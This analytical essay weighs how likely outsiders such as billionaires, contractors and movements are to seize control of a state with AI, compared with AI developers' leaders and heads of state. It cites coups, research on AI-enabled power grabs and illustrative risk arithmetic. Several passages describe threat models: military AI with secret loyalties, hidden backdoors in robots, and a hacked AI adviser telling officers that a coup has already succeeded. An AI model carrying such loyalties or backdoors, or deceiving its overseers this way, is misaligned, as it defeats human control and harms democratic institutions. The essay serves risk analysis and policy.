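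A contractor might gain more by quietly changing what officials see. Suppose its software helped a tax agency choose companies to audit, and an engineer lowered the scores of the contractor's political allies. Officials would see a plausible list and have no reason to look for missing names. The Minab record was wrong for years without anyone trying to hide the mistake, so a deliberate change might also last a long time. There is no public evidence that Palantir has done this. Such a change would protect the contractor from one agency but would not give it command of the state.

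Contractors also have an advantage over political donors, who must pay again at every election. The government pays the contractor, and renewing the contract is the easiest choice for each new administration. Emile Ayoub of the Brennan Center told the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) that industry has become influential in national security policy and has portrayed heavy regulation of AI as a security liability. If a government came to depend on one contractor for its army, police and tax records, ministers might hesitate to investigate that company. Such hesitation would give the contractor lasting influence over decisions that affect it, though still far from control of the government.

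### What can limit contractors and their customers

Buying from several suppliers protects a state from its contractor, but it doesn't protect citizens from the state. France's foreign intelligence service is replacing Palantir with a French product, according to The Next Web, and France and Germany are backing a European rival. But a government that owns its whole surveillance system can misuse it as easily as one that rents it from Palantir, and perhaps more easily, because no supplier can object.

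Competition among suppliers reduces an agency's dependence on them only if they can replace one another. If two companies each run half of an agency's systems, the agency depends on both. An agency could require each bidder to agree to export the records, matching rules, permissions and past analysis in a documented format, and to show every year that another company can load them. This would cost money, and small agencies might not have the staff to judge the test. Setting this requirement before signing the contract would still be much cheaper than adding it after ten years of building on one product.

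Logs can protect both the state and its citizens if someone independent keeps a copy. They could show that an engineer changed a score, an officer searched for a former wife, or a commander dismissed a warning about old intelligence. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that nobody checks the result afterwards, rather than whether a human or a machine made the decision. Inspectors general are supposed to make such checks inside US agencies, but in January 2025 Trump dismissed more than a dozen of them, including the one at the Defense Department.

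In March 2026 more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether it had used Maven to identify the Minab school as a target, and 46 Senate Democrats sent a similar request, according to Air Force Times. They were in the minority and could not force an answer, but from January 2027 they will control the committees that can issue subpoenas. Senator Ron Wyden, who was dissatisfied with Palantir's reply about its work for ICE, plans to ask again, and Representative Melanie Stansbury has named the company as a possible target for investigation. Congress can also cut Maven's budget, which is easier to find now that it has its own line, though few members may want to do so during a war.

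Courts have stopped some uses. In 2023 Germany's constitutional court ruled that laws in Hesse and Hamburg allowed police to analyse linked data too freely. Hesse, whose police were using Palantir software, had to set stricter conditions for searches, but the court did not ban the software. Such rulings limit the police whichever company they use, but citizens must first find out about a system and be able to challenge it.

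People often learn about these contractors' dealings with governments from press reports. The Swiss magazine Republik described how hard Palantir had tried to sell its software to the Swiss government. Palantir went to court to make the magazine print its replies, and in June 2026 a Zurich court rejected 22 of its 23 claims, according to Masnick and Cushing on the news site Techdirt.

Contracts are a weaker protection than laws. They bind only the parties that sign them, as Lawfare notes, and enforcement depends on what the supplier can still see and control once its model is inside a government system. If an agency and its contractor both want to use people's data in a new way, they can change their contract without those people having any say. Limits on how the data is used therefore have to come from legislation that neither party can waive.

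## Whether a private actor could build or hire armed force

Laws limit contractors only if police and, as a last resort, soldiers enforce them. An outsider with its own armed force might try to ignore the law or remove the people who make it.

A president can sometimes take full control without soldiers by filling the courts and the legislature with supporters. Davidson told AXRP that Venezuela, a fairly healthy democracy in the mid-twentieth century, had become authoritarian in this way by 2020. An outsider has no office to use like this and would have to push out the people in office. Those people will stay unless the outsider can defeat their defenders or convince the defenders that nobody else will fight.

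### Four military paths to a coup

Today plotters need human soldiers for either purpose. Davidson and colleagues describe four paths by which AI could replace them.

| Path | How the plotter gains force | What an outsider would need |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed command structure | The army's AI weapons openly obey one person, even against the law | A place at the top of the chain of command |
| Secret loyalties | The army's AI weapons secretly obey someone outside the chain of command | An insider's help, or a contract to train the weapons' AI |
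| Hacking | The plotter disables some of the army's AI weapons and takes over others | Far better hacking ability than the army's defenders |
| Rapid, secret build-up | The plotter designs and makes new weapons | A lead in weapons research, and factories |

Building up a force is the only path that could work in a country whose army has not widely deployed autonomous weapons. None of the paths requires control of the whole army. Davidson said on the AXRP podcast that a plotter might need only 10 per cent of a military's AI systems to be secretly loyal, if the other 90 per cent were designed to do nothing in a constitutional crisis.

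An outsider could not use a flawed command structure directly, but might finance a president who could. Defence software suppliers are the outsiders best placed to plant a secret loyalty. An army's weapons would be easier to hack if one AI project had designed most of them in a hurry, since they might all share the same few flaws. But the army could ask that project to look for the flaws first.

### What a private build-up would require

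In Davidson and colleagues' build-up scenario, an AI company replaces all its employees with AI, invents years' worth of technology in months, raises trillions of dollars, and builds factories and general-purpose robots. When the government tries to break up the company, the chief executive has the robots make thousands of tiny drones, which attack key officials and patrol the capital. The factories are legal and public until the robots make the drones, and only their final purpose is secret.

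Davidson and colleagues name heads of state, senior military officers and executives of AI projects as people who might try to seize power. A car or drone manufacturer would already have the factories, but not exclusive access to AI that does years of weapons research in months. The table lists what else it would need.

| Requirement | What AI could reduce | Who might still notice |
|---|---|---|
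| Design | The number of engineers | The AI provider, if the model is hosted |
| Components | The work of ordering and record-keeping | Suppliers, banks and customs officers |
| Factories | The number of production workers | Neighbours, power companies and safety inspectors |
| Testing | Some physical trials, through simulation | Neighbours, aviation authorities and intelligence services |
| People | Most staff, and eventually fighters | The remaining staff and their families |
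| Concealment | The effort of keeping a cover story consistent | Auditors and investigators, who can use AI too |

AI most reduces the need for people, who have often been the source of leaks. Davidson and colleagues cite a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to own and run, which could fall below $1 with mass production. At $1 an hour, running 10,000 robots without a break would cost $88 million a year, compared with $1.6 billion at $18 an hour. Many billionaires could afford $88 million a year, but no robot on sale can replace a soldier.

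Components and factories are much harder to hide, and weapons must be built before they can threaten anyone. However, a factory's owner may have intentions that inspectors can't see. A plant that makes delivery drones may look harmless until it switches to making weapons. Inspectors would have a good chance of noticing a switch that took a year, but very little chance of noticing one that took a week. Davidson and colleagues therefore recommend that private actors not pursue powerful AI weapons research without substantial government oversight.

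The force would also have to be strong enough. An army that learned of the plan could attack the factory before it had produced many weapons. An outsider who relied on AI models that anyone can buy would probably design worse weapons than a major power, though perhaps still good enough to threaten a small state.

### Equatorial Guinea, 2004

Hiring soldiers is quicker than building weapons. In March 2004 Simon Mann, a former British special forces officer, gathered mercenaries to overthrow President Teodoro Obiang of Equatorial Guinea, a small, oil-rich African country. According to the government's account in the England and Wales High Court's *President of the State of Equatorial Guinea & Ors v Logo Ltd* (2005), the force included about 70 former South African soldiers and an advance group of about 20 already in the capital, Malabo. The plotters had bought 61 rifles, 20 machine guns, two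 mortars and some grenades and rocket launchers. They allegedly meant to install an exiled politician, Severo Moto, who had promised Mann money, a well-paid job and immunity from prosecution.

The known contributions to the plot total only about $2 million, even if all the allegations are true. Mark Thatcher, son of the former British prime minister, transferred about $285,000 and later pleaded guilty in South Africa in connection with chartering a helicopter for the plot. Other businessmen allegedly raised about $1.75 million, though those named denied involvement.

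Too many people knew about the plot. In late 2003 two former soldiers told a security analyst that they had been offered work on a coup, and he warned contacts in the Pentagon and British intelligence. Angola warned Equatorial Guinea on 5 March 2004. Two days later, Zimbabwean authorities arrested Mann and the mercenaries at Harare airport before they could load their weapons, and Equatorial Guinea soon arrested the advance group. Mann first denied planning a coup but later admitted it.

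Obiang's government told the High Court that the attack had a "realistic prospect of success" because there were few troops on the island where Malabo stands. The government was suing for damages, so it had a reason to exaggerate the danger, but its assessment is plausible. A small force might well have captured the president. Moto would then have needed the rest of the army, most of it on the mainland, to accept him.

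AI could have helped Mann plan the attack with fewer advisers. If robots had replaced his 70 men, the two recruits would have had nothing to report. He would still have had to buy the weapons and fly them across Africa, and the payments would have left records. The Privy Council noted in *Equatorial Guinea v. Bank of Scotland International* (2006) that documents from accounts in Guernsey had already identified some of those involved. Investigators with AI could search such records much faster if a court or a bank gave them access.

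### Venezuela, 2020

In May 2020, about 60 Venezuelan exiles and two American former soldiers set out by boat from Colombia to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Jordan Goudreau, who ran a small Florida security firm, had offered to prepare such a force for $1.5 million. He spent months seeking money from the Trump administration, Venezuela's opposition and rich Americans who hoped to invest in Venezuelan oil, according to ABC News' *Feds arrest ex-US Green Beret in connection to failed 2020 raid*. Very little money arrived, and the men in the camps ran short of food and weapons.

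Venezuela's government had infiltrated the group. SOFREP's *ex special forces operator tried but failed to overthrow venezuelan dictator* quotes Diosdado Cabello, a senior ally of Maduro, as saying, "We knew everything. Some of their meetings we had to pay for." Cabello may have been boasting, but there were many other signs of the plot. Colombian police had seized a shipment of the group's equipment, and the Associated Press published an investigation two days before the landing. Venezuelan forces intercepted both boats, killed at least six men and captured most of the rest. In 2024 American prosecutors charged Goudreau with arms smuggling, based partly on text messages and money transfers. His lawyer said he was innocent.

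A competent AI adviser would probably have told Goudreau to give up. Some opposition officials had already reached that conclusion and called the plan a suicide mission. Smaller camps would have left fewer places for Maduro's agents, but nothing suggests that Venezuelan units were ready to join the exiles, and better planning could not have changed that.

Goudreau failed to capture Maduro, but the United States sent commandos who seized him in a night raid in January 2026, and he was in a New York court again in July, according to the Jamaica Observer's *Venezuela's ousted leader Maduro back in US court* (2026). The raid did not replace the government, because his vice-president took over. Even if Goudreau's force of only 60 men had seized Maduro, it would have faced the same ministers and generals.

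### Wagner's mutiny, 2023

Yevgeny Prigozhin's Wagner group was far stronger than either of these forces. It had tanks, air defences and months of experience fighting in Ukraine. In June 2023 Russia's defence ministry ordered irregular units to sign contracts with the ministry, which would have ended Prigozhin's independent command. On 23 June he sent his men back into Russia and demanded the removal of the defence minister and the army's chief of staff. He claimed to have 25,000 fighters, though British intelligence reportedly thought there were about 8,000.

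Wagner occupied a military headquarters in Rostov without a battle. A column then drove towards Moscow and, by Prigozhin's account, came within 200 kilometres of it. His men shot down several aircraft on the way. American intelligence had reportedly noticed preparations days earlier, but Russia had not stopped him. He turned back on 24 June after the president of Belarus brokered a deal, and died in a plane crash two months later.

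Wagner was private mostly in name. Vladimir Putin later said that the state had paid its fighters about 86 billion roubles, roughly $1 billion, in the previous year. A billionaire who could spend $10 billion a year could afford ten such payrolls. But he could not buy tanks or recruit convicts from prisons, as Wagner did, unless a government let him. The East India Company also had government permission for its army, under a royal charter.

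Prigozhin already had the labour and weapons that AI might provide to another outsider, but no important general or minister publicly took his side. AI-controlled weapons might have let him continue without worrying about his men's morale, but they would not have won him allies. Many Russian soldiers let his column pass, whereas autonomous weapons under the Kremlin's control might have fired on it at once.

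### Coups as coordination

The soldiers who let Wagner pass behaved much as Naunihal Singh's theory of coups predicts. In *Seizing Power*, Singh studied 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 and found that success was strongly correlated with the plotters' ability to make victory look inevitable. He treats a coup as a coordination game, in which each player's best choice depends on what the others do. Choosing the wrong side is extremely dangerous, as The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* points out.

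Suppose an officer must either back a coup or resist it. Backing it is safer for him when

chance of success > F ÷ (F + S)

where F is what he loses by backing a coup that fails, and S is what he loses by resisting one that succeeds. If the two losses are equal, he should back the coup when its chance of success is above 50 per cent. If failed plotters face execution and resisters only lose their jobs, F might be nine times S, and he would need to be 90 per cent sure. The formula leaves out which government he prefers. A disliked government can therefore survive, and a disliked coup can win.

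Small differences in commanders' willingness to join a coup can decide whether it succeeds. Suppose one of ten commanders will act alone, a second will join after seeing one act, a third after seeing two, and so on, so that all ten eventually join. If the second commander instead needs to see two others act, nobody follows the first and the coup fails, even though the army is otherwise the same.

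Stronger plotters find it easier to look like winners, so the correlation Singh found does not show that belief matters more than strength. But it helps explain why rank is so useful. Singh distinguishes between coups launched from the top, middle and bottom of the military. Generals can call a meeting and announce that everyone has agreed, while junior officers usually have to seize something first. A private force starts outside the military. If its leader claims on the radio that the generals support him, the generals know whether he has spoken to them.

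In May 2024 Christian Malanga, an exiled Congolese politician, got further than Mann or Goudreau. He led about 50 armed men into a presidential palace in Kinshasa and broadcast live from it. But neither the building nor the broadcast gave soldiers any reason to think that other soldiers were with him. No army units joined him, and security forces killed him within hours.

Mercenaries have overthrown a government before. In 1978 the Frenchman Bob Denard landed in the Comoros, a poor island state in the Indian Ocean, with about 50 men, overthrew the president and reinstated the previous one. Denard then commanded the presidential guard for most of the next 11 years, until French troops removed him. The country was very weak, and he put a local politician in office instead of ruling himself. A rich outsider could probably repeat this in only a few countries, and would have to expect a stronger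 state to intervene.

Plotters without a large force might use AI to create the expectation that their coup will succeed. Davidson and colleagues imagine an army in which most officers consult the same AI adviser. Plotters hack it and use it to tell everyone at once that the coup has broad support and has already succeeded. The hackers in this scenario are officers, but a company that supplied the adviser could also try this. It would work less well if the army used advisers from several suppliers or if commanders telephoned each other.

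Fake videos of generals declaring their support would be easier to make. But once officers know that anyone can fake such a video, they may ignore real ones too and keep obeying the existing government until they hear from someone they trust. This would hinder an outsider more than a general, whose colleagues can meet him in person.

An outsider could take power without persuading soldiers only if the outsider's own force were so strong that the soldiers could see they would lose a fight. Otherwise, the outsider would need officers who can speak for part of the army. Those officers would then control the decisive force and could keep power for themselves.

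### Autonomous weapons in late 2026

Private actors have had few opportunities so far to use an army's own AI weapons. Activists say that drones which choose and strike targets independently have appeared in some conflicts, but armies have not deployed them widely, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

Governments have begun serious but slow talks on rules for autonomous weapons. On 21 November 2026, members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states, agreed in Geneva to draw up possible rules by 2028. About 100 countries wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026). The agreement does not settle whether the rules will be binding. Any member can block a text because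 the convention works by consensus.

Two years is a long time if AI weapons improve as fast as other AI. A rule that kept people in charge of each use of force would preserve soldiers' ability to refuse an illegal order, which would make a coup harder for a president, a secretly loyal supplier or a hacker. It would do less to stop a private build-up, since a treaty would not deter someone planning to overthrow a government. Countries depend on their own laws on private armies, weapons production and arms exports to stop that, and they can tighten those laws without waiting for an agreement in Geneva.

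## How outsiders compare with AI developers' leaders and with states

Outsiders have used money, followers, contracts and hired soldiers to influence governments, but they have rarely gained control of one. Developers' leaders and heads of state start from better positions, although there are far fewer of them than billionaires.

### Five conditions for dominance

To dominate a country, an actor has to try, get enough capability, get past anyone who wants to stop them, gain control of institutions such as the army and the tax office, and keep that control:

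chance of dominance = tries × gets capability × nobody stops them × gains control × keeps it

Each term is the chance of meeting that condition after meeting all the earlier ones. The table gives invented figures for one billionaire and one leader of a frontier developer.

| Condition | Billionaire | Developer's leader |
|---|---|---|
| Tries | 1% | 10% |
| Gets enough capability | 20% | 50% |
| Nobody stops them | 10% | 50% |
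| Gains control of institutions | 10% | 50% |
| Keeps it | 50% | 80% |
| All five | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 |

No single condition favours an AI developer's leader over an outsider by more than a factor of ten, but together the conditions make the leader a thousand times as likely to succeed.

The conditions also affect one another. Davidson and colleagues suggest that leaders might consider seizing power only if they see a clear opportunity. If so, people with a better chance of succeeding are also more likely to try. Davidson told AXRP that company leaders would quite probably use AI to increase their own influence somewhat. He gave Elon Musk's changes to Grok's instructions as an example. He thought it less likely that any of them would do something as drastic as planting a secret loyalty.

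The leader of an AI developer could use the company's AI without paying anyone for it. Davidson told 80,000 Hours that once AI matches top experts, a leader who secretly diverted 1 per cent of a developer's computing power could have the equivalent of a million people planning a takeover. An outsider who spends $10 billion a year gets about 228,000 AI workers, and opponents can buy the same model.

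Army insiders who attempted coups in the second half of the twentieth century succeeded about half the time. Davidson counts about 400 attempts, more than 200 of them successful, mostly in countries that were not mature democracies. Plotters tend to act when they think they can win, so an officer picked at random would have had a much lower chance. There is no similar count for private plotters. Simon Mann, Jordan Goudreau and Christian Malanga all failed, while Bob Denard succeeded in a very weak state.

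### How the actors compare

The table compares how likely a single actor of each type is to come to dominate a country. For a head of state, this means removing whatever checks remain on their power. Nobody has measured these chances, so the comparisons are judgements based on the cases and mechanisms in earlier sections.

| Actor | Chance for one actor | Main reason | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
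| Head of state | Highest | Already commands the army, police and ministries | Moderate: courts and soldiers resist far more in some countries than in others |
| Leader of a frontier developer | Lower, but well above any outsider's | Controls training and gets the best models first | Large: nobody knows whether a secret loyalty would survive testing |
| State contractor | Low | Works inside agencies, but officials can cancel its contracts | Large: it might train a government's AI with few outside checks |
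| Wealthy individual | Very low | Can buy AI, publicity and access, but commands no soldiers or officials | Moderate: the very richest can do far more than an ordinary billionaire |
| Movement | Very low | Has loyal members, but rarely enough voters or officers | Large: hidden supporters in an army are hard to count |
| Company outside AI | Lowest | Shareholders, regulators and AI suppliers can all stop it | Moderate: automation could remove resistance from its staff |

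The gap between the first two rows and the other four is better supported than the order within either group. For example, a developer's leader might outrank the head of a stable democracy, and a movement with followers among the generals would outrank most billionaires.

Heads of state rank first partly because many countries already have weak checks on their leaders. Davidson told AXRP that rulers of fairly autocratic countries such as China and Russia have already completed half or more of the steps towards an AI-enabled takeover. He said they could use their existing power to deploy loyal AI throughout society, and he found it hard to see how anyone would prevent this.

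A developer's leader has a technical problem that a ruler doesn't. Davidson expects armies to use hundreds of specialised AI systems to control different equipment, so a secretly loyal main model wouldn't be enough. That model would also have to help build the specialised systems in a way that left the leader in control. Military contractors would be reviewing the designs, and the army would already be looking for foreign spies. Davidson said that gaining control this way might turn out to be impossible.

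### One person's risk and the risk from a class

A single billionaire may be very unlikely to take over a country, but there are a lot of billionaires. If each member of a class has the same independent chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

class risk = 1 − (1 − chance per person)^(number of people)

If each of 3,000 billionaires has a 1 in 100,000 chance of concentrating power, the chance that at least one does so is about 3 per cent. If each of ten leaders of AI developers has a 1 in 100 chance, it is about 10 per cent. On these figures, one leader is a thousand times as dangerous as one billionaire, but the leaders as a group are only about three times as dangerous as the billionaires as a group. The ten leaders are also much easier to watch than the 3,000 billionaires.

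These figures only illustrate the arithmetic. If each billionaire's chance were 1 in 30,000, the two classes would be about equally dangerous. At 1 in 10,000, the billionaires' combined risk would be 26 per cent, well above the leaders'. Nobody has yet used advanced AI to take over a country, so there is no evidence for distinguishing a chance of 1 in 100,000 from one of 1 in 10,000.

It is also a poor assumption that billionaires' chances of success are independent, because the same developments would help or hinder many of them at once. Suppose that no billionaire could succeed in 99 per cent of possible futures, while in the other 1 per cent a freely available model gives each of them a 1 in 1,000 chance. Each billionaire's overall chance is still 1 in 100,000, but the chance that at least one succeeds is just under 1 per cent, rather than the 3 per cent it would be if their chances were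 independent.

If a billionaire finances a developer's leader who then seizes power, the takeover counts towards both classes, so adding 3 per cent to 10 per cent would count it twice. A coalition can also succeed where each member would have failed alone, so the separate figures may leave out some of the most dangerous cases.

Davidson told 80,000 Hours that three things work well together: existing political power and legitimacy, economic power, and the labour of superhuman AI. He agreed with his interviewer, Rob Wiblin, that an alliance between a political force and the leading AI company could be especially powerful, since a president would bring legitimacy and the company would bring the AI.

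A billionaire who allied with an AI developer would mainly bring money, which a successful developer would already have. An outsider would be more useful to a developer that was short of money, or to a politician who needed a television channel. Even then, these partners could drop the outsider once they no longer needed the money or the channel.

### What experts have estimated

Davidson's figures are the most direct forecasts, but they cover all AI-enabled coups in the United States. On AXRP in August 2025 he put the risk at 10 per cent, a number he called "very made up". He reasoned that there were perhaps two uncertain steps, each with about a 40 per cent chance, which gives 16 per cent for both. Someone would have to do something egregious despite any new safeguards, and the plan would have to work technically. He then wondered whether the total should be higher, because either a company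 or the president might attempt a coup.

A month earlier, in an interview with the Future of Life Institute, transcribed in The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, he guessed that the risk over the next 30 years was about 10 per cent, compared with around 2 per cent from existing political trends without AI. He called companies and the executive branch "the key threat actors" because American law did little to constrain the companies, and the courts and Congress were doing a poor job of constraining the president. The similar figures in the two interviews are not independent evidence, since both come from one person's intuition.

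He gave no figure for outsiders in either interview. His 10 per cent may include them, but nothing he said shows how much of it they account for.

Rose Hadshar, his co-author, gave no probabilities when she spoke to 80,000 Hours. She thought people should be very uncertain about which dynamics matter most. Power might end up with a group of company executives, a group of officials, or the central committee of an international AI project. She also thought a power grab might come at the end of a long, messy process, and that the organisation behind it may be a new mixture of AI systems and people. In that case, the six categories in the table could be out of date before anyone attempts a takeover.

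Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked a broader question in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They surveyed 272 AI experts about 24 risks in three rounds in late 2025. Between rounds, the experts could read one another's reasons and change their answers. One of the risks was "power centralization", defined as AI concentrating power and resources in certain groups, especially those that own or have access to powerful AI, and so increasing inequality.

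On average, the experts who rated this risk gave it an 18 per cent chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 if organisations and governments carried on as they were (95 per cent confidence interval about 12 to 25 per cent). Assuming governments and companies took practical, cost-effective precautions, the average estimate was 11 per cent. Of the whole panel, 23.5 per cent named power centralisation among their three greatest concerns, second only to weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8 per cent.

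The 18 per cent refers to catastrophic harm, defined as killing more than a million people, costing more than $100 billion, or doing comparable damage to something like democracy. It does not estimate how likely anyone is to dominate a country, since AI could cost people $100 billion by making markets less competitive without giving anyone control of a state. Saeri and colleagues also warn that their averages summarise experts' beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies.

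The survey also did not ask who would gain the power. Experts rated how vulnerable different groups were to each risk and how responsible each group was for addressing it. They judged AI users extremely vulnerable to power centralisation, and mostly held general-purpose AI developers and governments responsible for addressing AI risks. One expert wrote that the organisations developing AI are often best placed to capture its benefits. This single comment supports ranking developers above outsiders, but it is limited evidence.

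No published forecast estimates how likely outsiders are to dominate a country compared with developers' leaders or heads of state. The published rankings rest on arguments about access and authority, many of them from Davidson, Hadshar and their colleagues at Forethought.

### The case for ranking outsiders higher

There are thousands of billionaires, large companies and organised movements, and they face much less scrutiny than AI developers. AI auditors and regulators focus on the companies that train the strongest models. They have no reason to inspect a property investor's private office, and nobody monitors a downloaded model that runs there.

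Safeguards against one group can also help another. Hadshar points out that checking models for secret loyalties makes a company coup harder, but also removes a way for a well-meaning company to disable its systems if a government misuses them. Stronger government oversight of developers might help officials abuse their own position. A rule requiring developers to share their best capabilities more widely would weaken the developers' leaders, but might also give outsiders, such as billionaires with political plans, access to those capabilities.

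Many outsiders already have fortunes, newspapers and friends in government. Hadshar thinks economic power and control of information may matter more if AI progress is fairly slow, because both take time to build up. In that case no developer would pull far ahead, and a rich family could spend decades buying companies and media.

Hadshar worries that automation will make owners of capital so rich that the most powerful people can buy off anyone able to resist them. Other members of the elite may mistake this for ordinary corruption and not realise that they are about to lose power permanently. An outsider could exploit this as easily as a developer could.

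### The case for ranking them lower

Outsiders don't have exclusive access to the best AI, they depend on suppliers, and they have no legal authority over soldiers or officials. Each of these weaknesses makes the others harder to overcome. Unlike a president, who can give orders to the army even with mediocre AI, a billionaire has no legal authority and so needs exceptionally capable AI to force people to obey, which suppliers can refuse to sell.

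Arms manufacturers already make weapons, but Davidson told AXRP that they have needed soldiers to use them, and that several rival companies supply each army, so they would have had to conspire to seize power. Advanced AI could remove both obstacles, since autonomous weapons need no soldiers and one AI developer might design all of them. But this would help the AI developer much more than the company that owned the factory.

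An outsider might lose control of its robots to the developer. Davidson told 80,000 Hours that independent companies could all come to rely on the same superhuman AI to stay competitive. Whoever controlled that AI could put hidden backdoors in the machines it helped them build, and might then be able to take control of a robot army that a manufacturer had secretly assembled.

Davidson also knew of no private group that had developed a new technology and used it to seize a country. Anyone who ranks outsiders highly is therefore assuming they could do something with no known precedent. This is weak evidence about AI, though, because no earlier technology could replace soldiers, officials and workers all at once.

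For a single actor, the case for ranking outsiders lower is clearly stronger. The argument from numbers applies only to outsiders as a class, and it is less alarming than it first seems because most billionaires will never try to concentrate power. With the invented figures, 30 of the 3,000 would try, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of succeeding. Those 30 would account for all of the class's risk, but nobody could identify them in advance, and most of the resources they would use are legal.

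### What would change the order

Davidson lists the gap between the top developers and open-source AI among the signs to watch, because a wide gap gives a few people a large advantage over everyone else. A narrow gap is more worrying when the risk comes from outsiders, because they would find it easier to get enough capability if open-weight models almost matched the best closed ones. Developers' leaders would also face better-equipped opponents.

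In the invented example, suppose this raised a billionaire's chance of getting enough capability from 20 to 50 per cent, and halved the leader's chance of getting past opponents. The class risk would then be about 7 per cent for billionaires and 5 per cent for leaders, reversing their order. But the same open models would also help police, journalists and rivals stop the billionaire. If they halved the billionaire's chance of getting past opponents too, the class risk for billionaires would be just under 4 per cent, below the leaders'.

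Cheaper chips would mostly change how outsiders rank against each other. Billionaires can already afford a lot of AI labour, and another hundred thousand agents would add little. A movement with a small budget and many followers would gain more, because it could afford AI agents to serve as the organisers it lacks. A much larger fall in prices might let some billionaires train competitive models. They would then join Musk among the leaders of AI developers, who are more dangerous than outsiders.

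If a single developer dominated, most outsiders would rank even lower as possible concentrators of power relative to that developer's leader. Davidson and colleagues think the risk of a coup is significantly higher if only one project develops frontier AI. With two developers, each could check the other's models for secret loyalties. An army could also let one company's AI control a robot and give the other's the power to shut it down. A monopoly would remove both safeguards. The risk from developers' leaders could therefore rise even if only one such leader remained. For example, one leader with a 20 per cent chance of taking over would be more dangerous than ten with a 1 per cent chance each.

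An outside patron who had won over the head of the leading AI project would share that leader's advantage, at least until the leader broke the agreement. A government might also take over the project for national security reasons. The advantage would then pass to the head of state, who would have both the best AI and the army.

Automated armies would strengthen heads of state more than AI developers' leaders or outsiders. Soldiers could no longer stop a coup by staying in barracks or refusing to fire. Hadshar notes that a ruler could make military AI personally loyal without any one developer being far ahead, because several competing companies could sell the systems. The ruler would need only weak institutions and suppliers that did not all refuse to sell.

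Contractors would also become more dangerous if they trained or maintained the weapons' AI, and one of them might become more dangerous than the leader of an AI developer with no military business. Billionaires and movements would gain much less power unless they could hack the weapons or had an ally who controlled them. An army could limit all of these dangers by buying from several suppliers and making sure no single person could command enough machines for a coup.
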